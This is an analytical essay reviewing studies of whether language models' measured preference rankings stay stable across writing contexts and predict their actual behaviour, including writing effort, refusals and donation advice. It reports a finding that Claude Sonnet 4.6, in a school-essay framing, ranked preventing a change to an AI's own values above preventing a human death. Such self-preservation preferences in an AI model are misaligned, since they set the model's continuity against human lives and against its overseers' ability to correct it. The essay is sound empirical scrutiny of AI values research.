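Changing the task without favouring either option is a harder test of fixed preferences than adding a hint, because a hint gives the model a reason to change its answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) placed the same questions inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. A fifth version had only the question. The researchers set the task in a line before the options and added a line after them telling the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before it chose. The researchers left out invented personas because a model playing somebody else should answer differently.

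The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. In the first experiment, the models compared fifteen countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people and which is more democratic. The models' choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested paraphrases and temperature:

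| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, chance would produce about as many differences as temperature did. Context clearly produced more than chance would. The gap between context and paraphrase is less certain than the percentages make it look, because three cases out of thirty is a very small count. None of these figures measures how large a difference was.

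The second experiment is closer to a ranking of characters. It used fifty outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues studied, including averting one death in a given region, receiving a sum of money and stopping the shutdown of an AI. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order within each context, and fitted Thurstonian scores.

The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, in line with the strong correlations Mazeika and colleagues found when they changed wording and language. But the outcomes range from nuclear war to owing one dollar, and almost any context will rank those far apart. Among outcomes about human life alone, the correlation averaged 0.88, and 0.71 between each model's two most different contexts. These lower figures are more relevant to a dilemma about forty people in a fire, which is more like the outcomes in that group than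 those in the full set.

Trhlik and colleagues emphasise that 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs, and 21.9 per cent of all these comparisons were significant. On average, an outcome moved 2.5 places in a ranking of fifty. They also call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive model, with 33 per cent of comparisons significant, and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, with 12 per cent. But the average move was similar in both models, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's shifts may be easier to detect because its answers are more consistent.

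Their figure for exchange rates also needs care. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one score by the other in each of the five contexts, with "no change" fixed at zero, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Mazeika and colleagues calculated a different exchange rate, between numbers of lives. Comparing the two extremes of five estimates also inflates the result. If the contexts made no difference and each ratio had a random error of 10 per cent, the largest would still typically be 1.26 times the smallest. The average factor between two contexts is a fairer summary, and for the median pair it was 1.55.

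When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose within a school essay, preventing one death ranked below preventing a change to an AI's own values for six of seven world regions. This happened for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who used only the school essay could have published an alarming result that the bare question doesn't reproduce.

The bare question is not a neutral reference point, though. In the second experiment, only the Reddit context's rankings differed more from the others than the bare question's did. In the first, compared with their average, all five models leaned more towards countries of the Global North under the bare question and more towards the Global South in the video script.

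It remains unclear what the contexts change. A model may value things differently while it writes a Reddit post, or it may pick the option it expects a Reddit reader to prefer. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate the two. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting what a model will write on Reddit, but it matters for describing the model's own values, because in the second case the ranking partly reflects what the model expects Reddit readers to prefer.

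### Does an answer count as an action?

A more basic objection is that an answer of "A" or "B" shows only what a model says when asked a question that looks like a questionnaire. Nobody is rescued as a result, and current models can probably tell. People also say they would do things in a hypothetical fire that they wouldn't do in a real one. There is some evidence of a gap even between two kinds of answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that *Alignment Revisited* compared stated principles with concrete choices and found that they diverge substantially.

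Mazeika and colleagues reply to part of this. They asked open questions, such as which one painting from a museum in Boston the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model, answering in its own words, named the painting with the highest score. The largest models did so in over 60 per cent of questions, and the share grew with model size. On this view, a language model acts by producing text, so a free answer that matches the scores counts as behaviour that follows them.

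Sixty per cent is a good result for this test. With ten paintings, a random pick would be right 10 per cent of the time, and a model can miss the top painting just because two have almost equal scores. The result shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the letters. But the question about the painting is as hypothetical as the forced choice, so the result doesn't address the part of the objection about real consequences.

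In the same work, Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the forced choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its free answers matched its highest-scoring option in 36.6 per cent of questions before the training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Changing the forced choices may therefore have changed the free answers too. The evidence is weak, because the old preferences already agreed with the assembly's on most pairs, and some free answers could have matched both the old and the new preferences.

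Tim tested his value rankings in longer conversations. He used Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one language model, the auditor, talks to another and probes its behaviour over many turns. For each of twenty pairs of values, the auditor held four conversations with each of four models, and a grader scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model expressed each value. The rankings usually predicted which value a model would express more strongly, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores were closer together. They predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models.

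This test goes further than the museum question because the models were not told they were choosing between two values. But it is small and rather easy, since it used only values on which the rankings showed strong preferences and large differences between models, and so left out close cases. With twenty pairs, random guessing would match fourteen or more about 6 per cent of the time.

### Offering a model what it prefers

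All 28 fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* passed the held-out test. The researchers then directly tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly.

Each model was told that it was taking part in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and an otherwise identical prompt named one from the bottom third of the same subject area. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes. Each combination of model, task and subject area had 75 pairs, for a total of 8,400.

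The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with an interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Grouping the results by model and writing task also gives 28 combinations, and the preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of them. The researchers ran three other comparisons to check that the quality of the texts could change at all:

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first | Combinations with a reliable gain |
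|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for a strong effort instead of none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | – |

The judges could therefore detect better writing, and the models could produce it. The preferred outcomes may still have an effect of two or three points, far less than the effect of asking for effort. A wider gap between the two scores didn't help either, and models wrote no better for 1,000 human lives than for nothing. Turning on reasoning made no difference in the essays.

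The last row of the table complicates the conclusion that preferences don't motivate models, because models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful. The researchers chose these harmful causes because training had probably taught models to oppose them, and left them out of the rankings, where they would presumably have come last. In three of the four subject areas, even the low-ranked outcomes were good, such as saving a single person. The study is therefore strong evidence that differences among mostly good outcomes don't affect writing quality, but it doesn't show whether a ranking that also contained serious harms would predict when a model writes badly.

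The prompts may also have been unconvincing. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, one reader wrote that it is hard to keep a prompt realistic while telling a model that lives depend on an essay. The reply was that this is indeed difficult, but a more insistent prompt would reveal to the models what the researchers wanted to see. The burning building has the same problem, so a lack of realism can't be a reason to trust the ranking and dismiss the null result.

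*Do LLMs Have Desires?* also explains that the result matters because the rankings reproduced some disturbing preferences. They placed people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. It is mildly reassuring that these preferences don't make a model write better essays, but this doesn't show that the model would ignore them when asked to choose between two people.

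### Refusals, advice and persistence

Tim also tested refusals, with similarly little success. He wrote ten questions that models sometimes refuse, such as one asking why women drive badly, and added versions that appealed to values each model ranks highly. For Grok-4, which ranks "academic excellence" highly, the user also boasts about a calculus exam. If the ranking governed refusals, the models should have refused these versions less often.

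Across all models they did not. The only exception was Grok-4, which accepted more of the reworded questions in a second set written by Claude, with a p-value of 0.02. Four models and two sets of questions give eight chances for such a result, and at least one would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Tim suggests that training instils something like fixed rules about refusals, which override other values. That is plausible, but his test was also weak. Answering the question about drivers does nothing for academic excellence, so a preference for academic excellence would give a model no reason to comply.

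Other studies found more of a connection between preferences and behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same question a few months earlier in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. This doesn't contradict the writing competition, which measured quality rather than persistence, but it counts against the broad claim that such preferences never affect what a model does.

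Abels and colleagues fitted preferences to models' answers about dividing money and helping the environment. They then used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of several economic games, where no later rounds could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model. Predictions can therefore be less accurate in a new setting even when the choices in both settings are explicit.

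So far, preferences have carried over best when the new behaviour is itself a choice or a recommendation, and worst when they would have to affect how much effort the model makes. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get a bed and follows the answer, the letter "A" has real consequences whether or not any desire lies behind it. But the hospital's prompt will also contain medical notes, house rules and perhaps a doctor's opinion, and additions of this kind changed models' choices in Blandfort and Trhlik's work. Their results are a bigger problem for predicting the hospital's case than the original ranking's reliance on letter answers.

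The researcher could test the forty characters in a setting much closer to action. The model would run a simulated dispatch system with one free ambulance and two callers, who have the same descriptions as before. It would send the ambulance with a software command, amid a stream of routine jobs. The researcher would score only pairs that were absent from the original fit. If the ranking predicts 88 per cent of the written choices and 85 per cent of the dispatches, the objection is much weaker for this kind of decision. If accuracy drops to 60 per cent on the dispatches while the model dispatches consistently, the ranking describes how the model answers a moral question but poorly predicts where it would send the ambulance.
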